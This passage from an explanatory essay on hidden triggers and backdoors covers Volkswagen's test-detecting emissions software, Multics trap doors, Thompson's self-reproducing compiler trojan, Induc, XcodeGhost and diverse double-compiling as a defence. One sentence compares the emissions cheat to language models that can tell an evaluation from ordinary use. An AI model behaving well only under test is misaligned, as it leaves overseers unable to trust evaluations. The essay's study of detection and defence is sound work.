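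These results are encouraging, but the tool covers only three kinds of trigger, and Fratantonio and colleagues admit that it may have missed others in the apps they took to be harmless. Other researchers later rebuilt the tool, tested the approach on more than 500,000 apps and concluded that it raised too many false alarms for automatic use. A narrow trigger is also not always malicious. In *Resilient Decentralized Android Application Repackaging Detection Using Logic Bombs*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2018) put logic bombs into apps to detect unauthorised repackaging.

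### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program would ever delete the user's files. Someone could take any program that contains no instruction to delete files and add one at the end. The new program would delete the files exactly when the original one stopped, so the detector would also determine whether the original stops, contradicting Turing's result. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that is correct for every program. A tool can still answer correctly for many programs and give no verdict on the rest, or catch every program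 that deletes files but raise some false alarms. Engineers can also restrict how they write programs so that a tool can always decide, or prove by hand that one particular program never deletes files.

### Where testing is enough, and where proof helps

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* sets out some obvious exceptions to Dijkstra's statement. If a function has few enough possible inputs, testers can show that it has no bugs by trying them all. They can also limit the claim to a range they can test in full, such as every date within 10,000 years of today for a calendar function. Or they can divide the inputs into classes, prove that if one member of a class works then all do, and test one from each, which is Dijkstra's own way of using a program's structure.

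Faster machines have also made exhaustive testing possible in more cases. At a billion multiplications a second, a circuit could now try all of Dijkstra's pairs in about seven months, and a thousand copies could do it in five hours. But modern processors multiply 64-bit numbers, which have 2¹²⁸ pairs, and the same thousand copies would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

Incomplete testing is still valuable. Butler and Finelli reproduce data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) pointed out that scheduled air travel is very safe, even though he has doubted for decades that anyone could prove the one-in-a-billion claims made for its software. An engineer may therefore be right to trust a system without being able to justify the exact failure rate claimed for it. This experience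 is less reassuring about logic bombs, because testing lowers the failure rate by removing the faults that appear most often in tests, and the author of a logic bomb tries to make sure that it never appears in one.

*Formal proof* can cover inputs that nobody tests. An engineer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves mathematically, often with software, that the program meets it for every possible input. For the greeting program, the specification might require it to print "Hello, " followed by the user's name on every date. The proof would fail because of 1 April 2031, so the engineer would discover the trigger without having suspected that date.

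But a proof only shows that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. If it required only that the output contain the user's name, a program that printed "Goodbye, Ada" instead of a greeting could still be proved correct. The newsletter essay contains a real example. Its author wrote a short specification for a function that finds the item before a given one in a list, and noticed only while checking the essay that it rejected some correct answers.

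Leaving something out of the specification is more dangerous when someone may have planted code deliberately. A specification for the script that Makwana edited at Fannie Mae might have required it to check the servers' storage connections every morning. His version could have met that requirement on 31 January 2009 and then wiped the servers. To rule that out, the specification would also have had to forbid the script from doing anything else. Such a rule is hard to write for a large program that legitimately deletes files and contacts other machines.

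Proof also takes far more work than running some tests, according to the newsletter essay, and a half-finished proof is of little use, whereas even a few tests may find a real bug. Proof tools can raise false alarms when they fail to deduce something obvious to the programmer. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that these tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

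## Software that recognised the test: Volkswagen's emissions controls

The triggers at UBS PaineWebber, Fannie Mae and Eaton were conditions that testers were unlikely to try. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that instead detected when a laboratory was running an official emissions test, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

### The laboratory test

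Before selling a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets legal pollution limits. One limit covers nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to ozone and fine particles in the air and that researchers link to asthma attacks.

Testers run the car on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed speed profile, which sets the car's speed at every moment, while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city journey with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.77 km. The rules are public and also fix details such as the temperature of the laboratory, so that tests are repeatable and the same for every manufacturer. As a result, engineers also know in advance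 exactly what conditions the car will be tested under.

US law prohibits *defeat devices*, which make emissions controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. General Motors broke this rule before Volkswagen did. In the early 1990s, it built Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, while laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. The richer mixture stopped the engine from stalling but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit, and the company paid an $11 million fine.

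### How the software recognised a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine controller's software and from technical documents by Bosch, which made the controller. The controller is a small computer that reads the car's sensors and sets, among other things, how much fuel to inject. The Bosch documents call the test detector the "acoustic condition".

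When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. In one version the permitted temperatures ran from −50 to 140 °C, so nearly every car passed. The software then treated the journey as a test until something ruled that out.

The main check compared distance with elapsed time. Ten minutes into FTP-75, every car has covered almost the same distance, because every driver follows the same speed profile. For each test it was meant to recognise, the controller stored two curves giving the longest and shortest distances consistent with that test at each moment. A car that joined a motorway would soon exceed the upper limit, and one stuck in traffic would eventually fall below the lower limit. Once the car's distance had gone outside the curves for every stored test, the software switched to its road settings and kept them until the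 next start.

Bosch's documents from 2009 show seven pairs of curves. A December 2014 version of the software for the Volkswagen Passat had ten, and for three of these it also checked the steering wheel. A car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out those three pairs. One of the three was loose enough to fit ten different official tests, and without the steering check it would probably have fitted much ordinary driving as well. Contag and colleagues found this check in only four versions of the software, all apparently from December 2014.

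The detector mainly had to avoid mistaking a test for a journey, which could make the car fail. If it mistook a journey for a test, the car ran cleaner than Volkswagen intended. But according to an account of the criminal case on DieselNet, a website about diesel engines, by 2012 Volkswagen's engineers suspected that too much driving in test mode was damaging parts of the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They activated the steering check at the same time, to make detection more reliable.

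### What it changed

The controller held two sets of values for running the engine, and the acoustic condition selected between them. The test settings reduced NOx, but every way of doing this has a drawback:

- **Exhaust gas recirculation** feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. Contag and colleagues cite a lawsuit by New York State, according to which Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, instead of the required 120,000.
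- **A NOx trap** stores the gas for between 30 seconds and five minutes. The engine then has to run on a richer fuel mixture for a few seconds to clear the trap, which uses more fuel and produces more soot.
- **Selective catalytic reduction** breaks down NOx by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. The driver has to keep the urea tank filled, and several Volkswagen models reportedly injected less of it outside tests.

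The road settings therefore reduced the strain on the filter or saved fuel or urea, but increased NOx emissions. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, explained the motive in a guilty plea reposted by Derechos. In about 2006 he and his colleagues began to design a new diesel engine. They soon realised that it could not meet the stricter American limits and also satisfy customers, so they turned to software that would cheat the test.

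### How road measurements exposed it

European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of NOx on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to find out whether diesel cars in the United States did the same. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, says that the award was about $69,000 and that luck played a major role.

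For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars, borrowed a third from a private owner and measured their exhaust on the road with portable equipment. They used five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, but they drove only Vehicle B on all five. One route followed nearly the same Los Angeles streets that regulators had used to develop the original version of the official test. They also drove Vehicle B almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

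| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 2.0 litres | 2.0 litres | 3.0 litres |
| NOx control | NOx trap | Urea injection | Urea injection |
| FTP-75 in the laboratory (limit 0.043 g/km) | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | Not tested |
| On the five road routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | Around or below the limit, except about 10 times on a mountain road |

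Faulty equipment could not explain a gap this large. In a side-by-side test on Vehicle B, the researchers' portable instruments measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's measured 0.018. None of the cars had shown a fault. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because a urea system does little until it heats up. Vehicle B met the limit on some flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, but averaged six times the limit over the long trip.

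Thompson and colleagues suggested that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst or be saving urea, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both cars were working as intended. They did not accuse anyone of cheating or name the manufacturers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens.

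The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then investigated and demanded an explanation from Volkswagen, which admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained defeat devices. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that about 482,000 cars were involved and that they emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company told regulators that three generations of its cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests.

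The criminal case covered more vehicles, about 590,000. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, a $1.5 billion civil settlement and the indictment of six executives and employees. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in Detroit in 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

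### What reading the firmware added

The road measurements showed that the cars polluted far more outside the laboratory, but not why. An undersized catalyst might have had a similar effect. To find the cause, somebody had to examine the controller's *firmware*, the software stored in the device.

Felix Domke, an independent researcher and one of Contag's co-authors, started with his own car, a Volkswagen Sharan. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he describes finding the acoustic function in the code and then confirming that it worked by driving the official test profile and recording the controller's data.

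Contag and colleagues wanted to search many versions of the firmware, so they built a tool called CurveDiff. It uses *static analysis*, which means examining code without running it:

1. CurveDiff translates the binary into a form that is easier to analyse and finds every place where the firmware reads a value from a stored curve.
2. It looks for two readings that use the same elapsed time but different curves, and checks whether the firmware compares both results with the same quantity. This is how the code would test whether the distance lay between an upper and a lower limit.
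3. It extracts the two curves and compares them with the published profiles of official tests. If a profile fits between them, the firmware is checking for that test.

The team collected 963 firmware images (complete copies of a controller's software) from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The tool finished analysing 924 of them and found the test-detecting logic in 406, or 44%. The paper's introduction gives 926 rather than 924, without explaining the difference. In 73 of the 406, Volkswagen had set all the curves to values that no journey could match, which left 333 images with at least one working check. These figures count software versions, and many versions belong to the same car model, so 44% is not the share of Volkswagen's cars that had the logic.

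This evidence is much harder to explain innocently than high emissions on a hill, because a controller has no obvious engineering reason to compare a journey with the official test profiles of several countries. In at least 247 firmware images, the detector changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation. Old versions of Bosch's documents show that the detector's result fed into one or two parts of the engine software in 2005, that the comparison of distance with time first appeared in May 2007, and that by 2009 the result fed into nine or ten parts. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it by filling in the values.

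They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. About 27 minutes after the engine started, the car's software began to clear the NOx trap less often. The standard European test lasts just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test. A timer does not strictly detect one, but it can have much the same effect.

CurveDiff would have missed the Fiat timer, which the researchers found by reading the documents and firmware themselves. The tool searches for one particular design, which they knew about because Volkswagen's cheating had already been exposed. Many of the documents came from car enthusiasts, and the researchers could not be completely sure that these were authentic, although the parts they checked matched the code. A reviewer with no reason for suspicion would probably not have found the detector as easily, especially under the name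 "acoustic condition".

### Why more laboratory tests would not have helped

Each new input that testers try gives them a small chance of hitting a rare trigger. Repeating the official test on a Volkswagen gave them almost no chance of exposing the defeat device, because the software switched to full emissions controls when it detected the test. Suppose that 99% of cars without a defeat device pass, and 99% of cars with one pass too. A pass is then equally likely either way, so even a thousand passes are no evidence that a car lacks the device. The same problem arises with language models that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

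Another official test might not have helped either. The California laboratory also ran the two cars through US06, a profile with higher speeds and harder acceleration. Vehicle B stayed about 97% below the FTP-75 limit, and Vehicle A exceeded it by 58%, still far less than on the road. Contag and colleagues found curves for US06 in the firmware of some models.

One remedy is to make the test unpredictable. When Thompson and colleagues wrote their report, European officials were considering randomly generated speed profiles for the laboratory, as well as road tests with portable equipment. A random profile would probably have taken a Volkswagen outside its stored curves. But the steering wheel would still have stayed straight in the laboratory, and Fiat's timer would have worked in any test that ended within 27 minutes.

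Measuring cars in ordinary use avoids these problems, as long as the software cannot recognise the measurement. Thompson and colleagues had the advantage that nobody expected their tests, but their equipment weighed roughly 150 kg and was attached to the exhaust, so a manufacturer that expected such tests could try to detect them. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add further checks for defeat devices and stop relying only on laboratory tests, as NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported.

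Measurement in ordinary use also relies on the hidden behaviour occurring often. The Volkswagens polluted more on nearly every journey, so a few drives were enough to detect it. If the software had raised emissions on only one journey in 10,000, a hundred drives would have had about a 1% chance of catching it. The extra pollution would also have been trivial, but a logic bomb can do all its damage in a single run, with nothing to measure beforehand.

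## Thompson's compiler trojan

An engineer with access to the source code of Volkswagen's engine controller could, in principle, have found the test detector by reading the code. Reading the source code would not reveal a trojan inserted by a tampered compiler, because the source code stays clean. Two US Air Force officers described this attack in 1974. Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, built a working version about a year later.

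### Trap doors in Multics

In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) describe breaking into Multics, an operating system that let many people use one computer at once. The Air Force wanted to know whether people with secret clearance and people with top-secret clearance could safely share such a computer in the Pentagon. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not withstand a deliberate attack, though it was better than other systems of its day. They also thought that attacks by a team of experts could never prove a system secure, just as Dijkstra thought that testing could never prove a program free of bugs.

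An intruder who relies on an existing weakness loses access once somebody fixes it. Karger and Schell therefore studied ways to install a "trap door", their term for a backdoor, and described two that they did not build. One would sit in the part of the system that handled terminal input. People who typed normally would notice nothing, but one very unlikely string of characters would start a tool for reading and changing the computer's memory. Even a user restricted to a simple database program could have used it.

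The other trap door would sit in the compiler. An intruder who changes only a program's binary leaves the source code clean, but the change disappears when somebody recompiles the program. Careful staff could therefore remove such changes by regularly recompiling everything. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in PL/I, so an intruder could alter the PL/I compiler to add a trap door whenever it compiled part of that core. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so the altered compiler could pass the alteration on to each new version of itself. The trap doors would then survive even a complete recompilation of the system.

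The trap door that Karger and Schell built was simpler. They changed the binary of one privileged routine so that it compared 72 bits supplied by the calling program with a stored password. If the two matched, the routine copied data between any two places in memory, including places the caller had no right to read or change. The password kept ordinary users from setting off the trap door by accident and was too long to find by trying every possibility. Karger and Schell put the change into both library copies of the routine and reset the files' modification dates, which staff checked regularly.

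The job took about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They thought a compiler trap door might cost five times as much, or 90 hours and $400, but it would survive recompilation, which had already caused them trouble. They had first put their trap door in a different routine and had to move it when they learned that programmers were about to recompile that routine. After the Air Force told Honeywell, the manufacturer, about the trap door, the company eventually removed it by recompiling the new routine.

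Karger and Schell, in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), describe another experiment, on the next model of Multics computer. They planted a trap door that was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until roughly a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system itself, but a tampered compiler would have put the trap doors back during recompilation.

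### A program that prints its own text

Thompson had read about the compiler trap door in the Air Force report. He explained his own version in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) builds it up in three steps, starting with an old student exercise of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code.

The obvious approach fails. To print a text, a program normally contains that text in quotation marks. A program that prints itself would have to contain a quoted copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The solution is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and fill the gap with the stored text when printing. In Python this takes two lines:

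```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text under the name `s`. The second line prints that text with a quoted copy of the whole text in place of `%r`. Python also turns `%%` into a single percent sign and starts a new line at `\n`. The output is exactly the two lines above. Programmers call such a program a *quine*.

Thompson points out that a self-reproducing program can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest, and that another program can easily write one. A compiler can therefore insert self-reproducing code into a program it compiles, and the extra material in that code can be a trojan.

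### A number that only the binary contains

Thompson next considers compilers that compile themselves. The Bell Labs C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler binary to compile each new version.

In C, as in Python, `\n` in a text stands for a new line. Computers store this newline character as a number, usually 10, so the compiler has to replace `\n` with 10. But the line of the compiler's source code that does this just tells it to replace `\n` with `\n`, without giving the number. This works because the old compiler binary already turns `\n` into 10, so it puts a 10 into the new binary when it compiles that line.

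Thompson uses the vertical tab, a rarely used character with the number 11, to show how such a number first gets into the binary. Suppose a programmer wants `\v` to stand for the character and adds a line to the compiler's source that translates `\v` as `\v`. The old compiler rejects the line because it does not yet recognize `\v`. The programmer writes 11 instead, compiles the source and installs the new binary. The compiler now accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile again. From then on, every new version will translate `\v` as 11, although the number is no longer in the source.

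This makes the source code tidier and isn't malicious. But it means that a compiler's behaviour can depend on code that a programmer once wrote in its source and later removed.

### A compiler that reinserts the trojan

Login is the Unix program that asks users for their names and passwords. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled login, it added code that accepted one fixed password for any account. Login's source code did not change, but anyone who glanced at the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration.

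He then added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the new binary whenever the compiler compiled itself. To do this it needed a copy of its own text, which it produced using the technique of the self-reproducing program. After compiling this source once and installing the result, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source, just as the programmer in his example could delete the number 11.

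| What happens | Source code | Compiler binary used | Resulting binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson compiles a compiler with both alterations | Altered | Clean | Altered compiler |
| He installs it, restores the original source and compiles that | Clean | Altered | Altered compiler |
| Somebody compiles login | Clean | Altered | Login with a backdoor |
| Somebody compiles the compiler again | Clean | Altered | Altered compiler |

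Only the first row of the table involves altered source code, and the step in the last row can repeat indefinitely. The compiler's trigger is source code that matches either the login program or the compiler itself, and its payload is the code the compiler inserts. The resulting login program has its own trigger, the fixed password, which lets an intruder into any account.

### Running the original code in 2023

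At a conference in March 2023, Thompson mentioned that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a developer of the programming language Go, asked him for it that September. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes how Cox ran the code on a simulated computer with an early version of Unix.

The trojan consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the self-reproducing part. It only looks for a few particular lines of text in the program being compiled and adds more text after them. Cox was surprised that it was so short, because he had imagined that the compiler would have to analyse the program's structure. In login, the trojan looks for the line that encrypts the password the user has typed, and adds a check for the password "codenih", where "nih" stands for "not invented here".

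The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one 12,918, about a fifth larger. When Cox used the altered compiler on the clean source code, he again got a compiler of 12,918 bytes. He installed it, recompiled both the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with "codenih". He also wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler, which makes a program written to print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. This version also survives when the compiler is rebuilt from clean source.

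Like Volkswagen's software, Thompson's code detected one form of inspection. The trojan inserted lines during the compiler's first stage, which prepares the source text for translation. Programmers could have the compiler print that stage's output, which might have revealed the inserted lines, so the trojan did nothing when this option was on.

Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975. It does not work with the version of Unix released in June 1974, and the files were last modified on 19 June 1975.

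### How another group noticed it

Thompson wanted to see whether anyone would discover the trojan, so he arranged for another Bell Labs group to copy the altered compiler. The group worked in Piscataway, New Jersey, on a version of Unix called the Programmer's Workbench. John Mashey, one of its members, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018) that the group took the binary as well as the source because an older compiler often could not compile the newest one. Ritchie kept adding features to C and then using them in the compiler itself.

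Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalls that the group recompiled the compiler and found that it had grown by one byte, then by another the next time. Thompson told Cox that a bug in the trojan added an extra zero byte to the stored text with each compilation. Cox adds that the file would have grown by two bytes at every second compilation, because that version of Unix rounded the length of a binary up to an even number. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the one Cox ran does not grow.

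Mashey remembers a different clue. In a November 1982 message, which Plotnick (1983) reposted in *Need trojan horse info*, he wrote that the compiler binary listed the name of a function that appeared nowhere in the source. He thought his group would never have found the trojan if Thompson had not put the extra code in a separate function. These memories are compatible, since Linderman (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalls that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names in the binary, possibly because it had grown.

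It is less clear how much the group understood. Thompson said in 2023 that they broke the trojan without finding out what it was. Mashey says he logged in to Thompson's computer and found the code there. His account seems more reliable, because he was describing his own part and had told much of the story before Thompson's lecture. The accounts also differ on how the trojan ended. Thompson says the group experimented with the compiler until it stopped reproducing the trojan, while Ritchie wrote, in a message also reposted by Plotnick, that after several months somebody copied a clean binary from another system.

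Both clues were in the binary, whichever came first. The group could have studied the compiler's source code for months without finding anything wrong. Thompson could easily have avoided both clues by fixing his bug and not putting the extra code in its own function.

### How far Thompson's moral goes

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. His demonstration proves an important part of this, since one working example refutes the assumption that clean source code always gives a clean binary. More skilled reviewers would not help, because the text they read contains no trace of the trojan. A formal proof about the source code would not help either, because it could be correct and still describe a different program from the one on the machine.

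Thompson's attack does not show that people can trust only code they wrote themselves, and even writing one's own code is not a reliable defence. A new login program would have escaped his trojan, but only because the trojan searched for one particular line. A compiler that altered every program it compiled would have altered the new one too. Thompson says he could also have attacked other programs that handle programs, or even the microcode, the lowest-level instructions built into a processor. Taken literally, then, "totally create" would mean making the compiler and the computer as well, which hardly anyone could do.

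The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. This is more practical, and most people choose software that way anyway. But the group in Piscataway got the trojan from Thompson and Ritchie, whom they had good reason to trust because the two were colleagues at the same company and had written the system they all used.

The demonstration also does not establish how well people can check binaries. Either a tool that listed function names or a difference in size was enough to expose this trojan. A more careful attacker would leave fewer clues, but more systematic checks exist, such as compiling the compiler's source with a second, independent compiler.

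Thompson's trojan was also fragile. It recognised the compiler's source code by the exact text of a few lines. If Ritchie had rewritten one of those lines, the altered compiler would have failed to recognise the source code and produced a clean compiler. Ritchie revised the compiler constantly, so this could have happened at any time. An attacker could search for looser patterns instead, but would then be more likely to alter the wrong program and cause errors that somebody might investigate.

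Developers can also avoid depending on a compiler that has always compiled itself. Each release of the Go compiler can be built with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to version 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that a trojan that exists only in Go binaries could not stay hidden, because anyone can repeat the whole chain. They would still need a C compiler to start it, but they could choose from several.

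Karger and Schell say their warning led to a rule in the US government's criteria for secure computer systems. For the highest class of system, developers had to produce new versions from source code with a compiler that was itself under strict change control. This makes it harder for an intruder to tamper with the compiler, but it would not remove a trojan already there when the controls began.

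### Induc and XcodeGhost

Cox thinks attackers have little need for anything as sophisticated as Thompson's trojan, because almost nobody checks whether the binaries they run match the published source. Two later attacks on programming tools were simpler but still put hidden code into programs whose own source was clean.

Induc, a virus that antivirus companies discovered in August 2009, infected Delphi, a set of tools for writing Windows programs. iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language* reports the security company Sophos's analysis of how it spread. An infected program looked for a copy of Delphi on the computer where it ran. If it found one, it replaced a standard library file with an infected version, and Delphi then included the virus in every program it compiled. Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs, according to iTnews' *Vendors warn over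 Win32.Induc virus that attacks Delphi*.

Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) explains that the original virus went unnoticed for several months because it did nothing except spread. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) reports that a more harmful variant appeared two years later.

Unlike Thompson's trojan, Induc reproduced itself through a modified library file and left the compiler unchanged. It kept a backup of the original file, so a developer could have restored it and compiled clean programs again, at least until somebody ran an infected program on the same computer. Thompson's trojan targeted only certain programs, whereas Induc infected every program that an infected copy of Delphi compiled, which gave antivirus companies thousands of samples to find.

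XcodeGhost appeared in 2015 and affected Xcode, Apple's software for making iPhone and Mac apps. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that somebody added a malicious file to copies of the Xcode installer and uploaded them to a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers in China used these copies because they were faster to download than Apple's, according to iClarified's *Apple Suffers Its First Major App Store Malware Attack* (2015).

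The malicious file contained code already in binary form. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* explains that the *linker*, the tool that joins the compiled parts of a program into one file, added this code to each app. At least two infected apps passed Apple's review and reached its App Store. eWeek's *XcodeGhost Malware Takes Aim at Apple App Store* (2015) counted at least 39 infected apps, including WeChat, a messaging app with about 500 million users. iClarified, citing Reuters, put the number in the hundreds.

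XcodeGhost was an extra file in a counterfeit Xcode installer. It did not reproduce itself, so it depended on developers downloading the counterfeit, and it did not have to survive a recompilation of the compiler. Apple removed the infected apps it knew about and worked with their developers to rebuild them with the genuine Xcode. Rebuilding was enough to remove the malicious code because the developers' own source had never contained it.

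## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

The developers who had used the counterfeit Xcode could replace it with a clean copy, but someone who suspects a trojan like Thompson's may have none, because every available binary of the compiler may descend from the altered one. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), people in computer security had taken it for granted that there was no defence.

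In 1998, Henry Spencer suggested checking one compiler with another in a few sentences on a mailing list. David A. Wheeler, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, worked out the details, named the method *diverse double-compiling* and first demonstrated it publicly in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005).

### How the method works

The checker starts with three things: a suspect compiler binary A, the source code S that A supposedly came from, and an independent compiler T for the same programming language. The steps are:

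1. Compile S with T. Call the resulting binary X.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compile S with A. Call the result Z.
4. Compare Y and Z bit for bit.

X and A will almost certainly differ even if nobody has tampered with anything, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions from the same source code. The checker therefore can't detect tampering by comparing X with A.

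However, X and A should behave the same way, because both are translations of S. In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler illustrates this with a short program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. S is also a program, but it outputs a binary instead of a number. If X and A both do what S specifies, they should produce the same output from the same input. In steps 2 and 3 that input is S, so Y and Z should be identical.

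Suppose that A contains Thompson's trojan. In step 3 the trojan recognises S and inserts itself into Z. But the checker never runs A in steps 1 and 2. T translates S as written, so X is clean, and X then produces a clean Y. The mismatch between Y and Z appears in step 4. With the compilers Cox ran, Y would have been 10,724 bytes long and Z 12,918.

| | A is clean | A contains Thompson's trojan |
|---|---|---|
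| X (S compiled with T) | Clean, but a different file from A | Clean |
| Y (S compiled with X) | Clean | Clean |
| Z (S compiled with A) | Clean | Contains the trojan |
| Y compared with Z | Identical | Different |
| Z compared with A | Identical | Identical |

The last row shows that checking whether a compiler can reproduce itself is not enough, because a well-made trojan passes that check. Thompson's early version failed it because of the bug that made the compiler grow.

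The checker should still compare Z with A. If A altered only the login program and did not copy its malicious code into new compilers, Z would be clean and would match Y, but it would differ from A. Z can also differ harmlessly from A if the developers built A with an older version of the compiler. Wheeler's dissertation extends the method to this case. The checker compiles the older version's source with T, uses the result to compile S, and compares the outcome with A.

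### The conditions, and what a match proves

Wheeler used theorem-proving software to show that a match means A corresponds to S, provided that several assumptions hold. The main ones are:

- **The compiler is deterministic.** Given the same source code and settings, the compiler that S describes must always produce the same binary. (Anyone who wants to check a neural network by repeating its training run faces a similar requirement.) T does not have to be deterministic.
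- **T can compile S.** It must also give every construct in S the meaning that the authors of S intended. T can be slow or produce code for a different type of processor, because it has to compile only this one program. If no suitable compiler exists, the checker can extend an existing one or write a small one.
- **T does not carry a trojan that affects S in the same way as one in A.** The same goes for the computers and the comparison program. T may contain other trojans, as long as they do not affect the result.

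If these conditions hold and Y, Z and A are identical, then A does what S specifies. This does not show that S is harmless. If somebody wrote a backdoor openly into the source code, T would translate it faithfully and the files would still match. On his web page *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, Wheeler cites Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2. In 2016, users discovered that it was quietly adding code that collected usage data to the programs it compiled. He does not think his method would normally catch something like that.

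An attacker could also exploit gaps between checks. Suppose the checker confirms version 1 of a compiler. The attacker then puts a self-reproducing trojan into the source code of version 2 and removes it from the source code of version 3. If the developers build version 3 with version 2, the binary of version 3 will contain the trojan, but someone who reads only the source code of versions 1 and 3 won't find it. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends checking every release before using it to compile another.

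A match is still valuable because it makes reading the source code worthwhile again. Reviewers may miss a cleverly disguised backdoor in source code, but they have a much better chance of finding it there than in a binary.

### Wheeler's demonstrations

For the 2005 paper, Wheeler checked version 0.9.22 of the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) with GCC, a much larger and very widely used compiler. He had no reason to suspect tcc, and only wanted to find out whether the method worked in practice. At first the files did not match. After much effort he found two causes:

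- **A bug in tcc.** Some machine instructions can store a small number in one byte instead of four, and tcc is supposed to use the short form where it can. The line of source code that decides this relied on a feature of C that tcc itself translated wrongly. As a result, a copy of tcc compiled by GCC chose the short form in some places where a copy compiled by tcc chose the long one. Both forms had the same effect when the program ran.
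- **Two unused bytes.** For one type of number, tcc wrote 12 bytes but used only 10 of them, and it never set the other two. When it stored a zero, the last byte came out as 0 or 201, depending on which compiler had built tcc.

Wheeler changed tcc's source slightly to avoid both problems, and the files then matched exactly. This showed that the method was practical, but it was weak evidence that tcc was clean. GCC had also compiled the earliest ancestor of the tcc he tested, so a trojan in GCC aimed at tcc could have got into both Y and Z.

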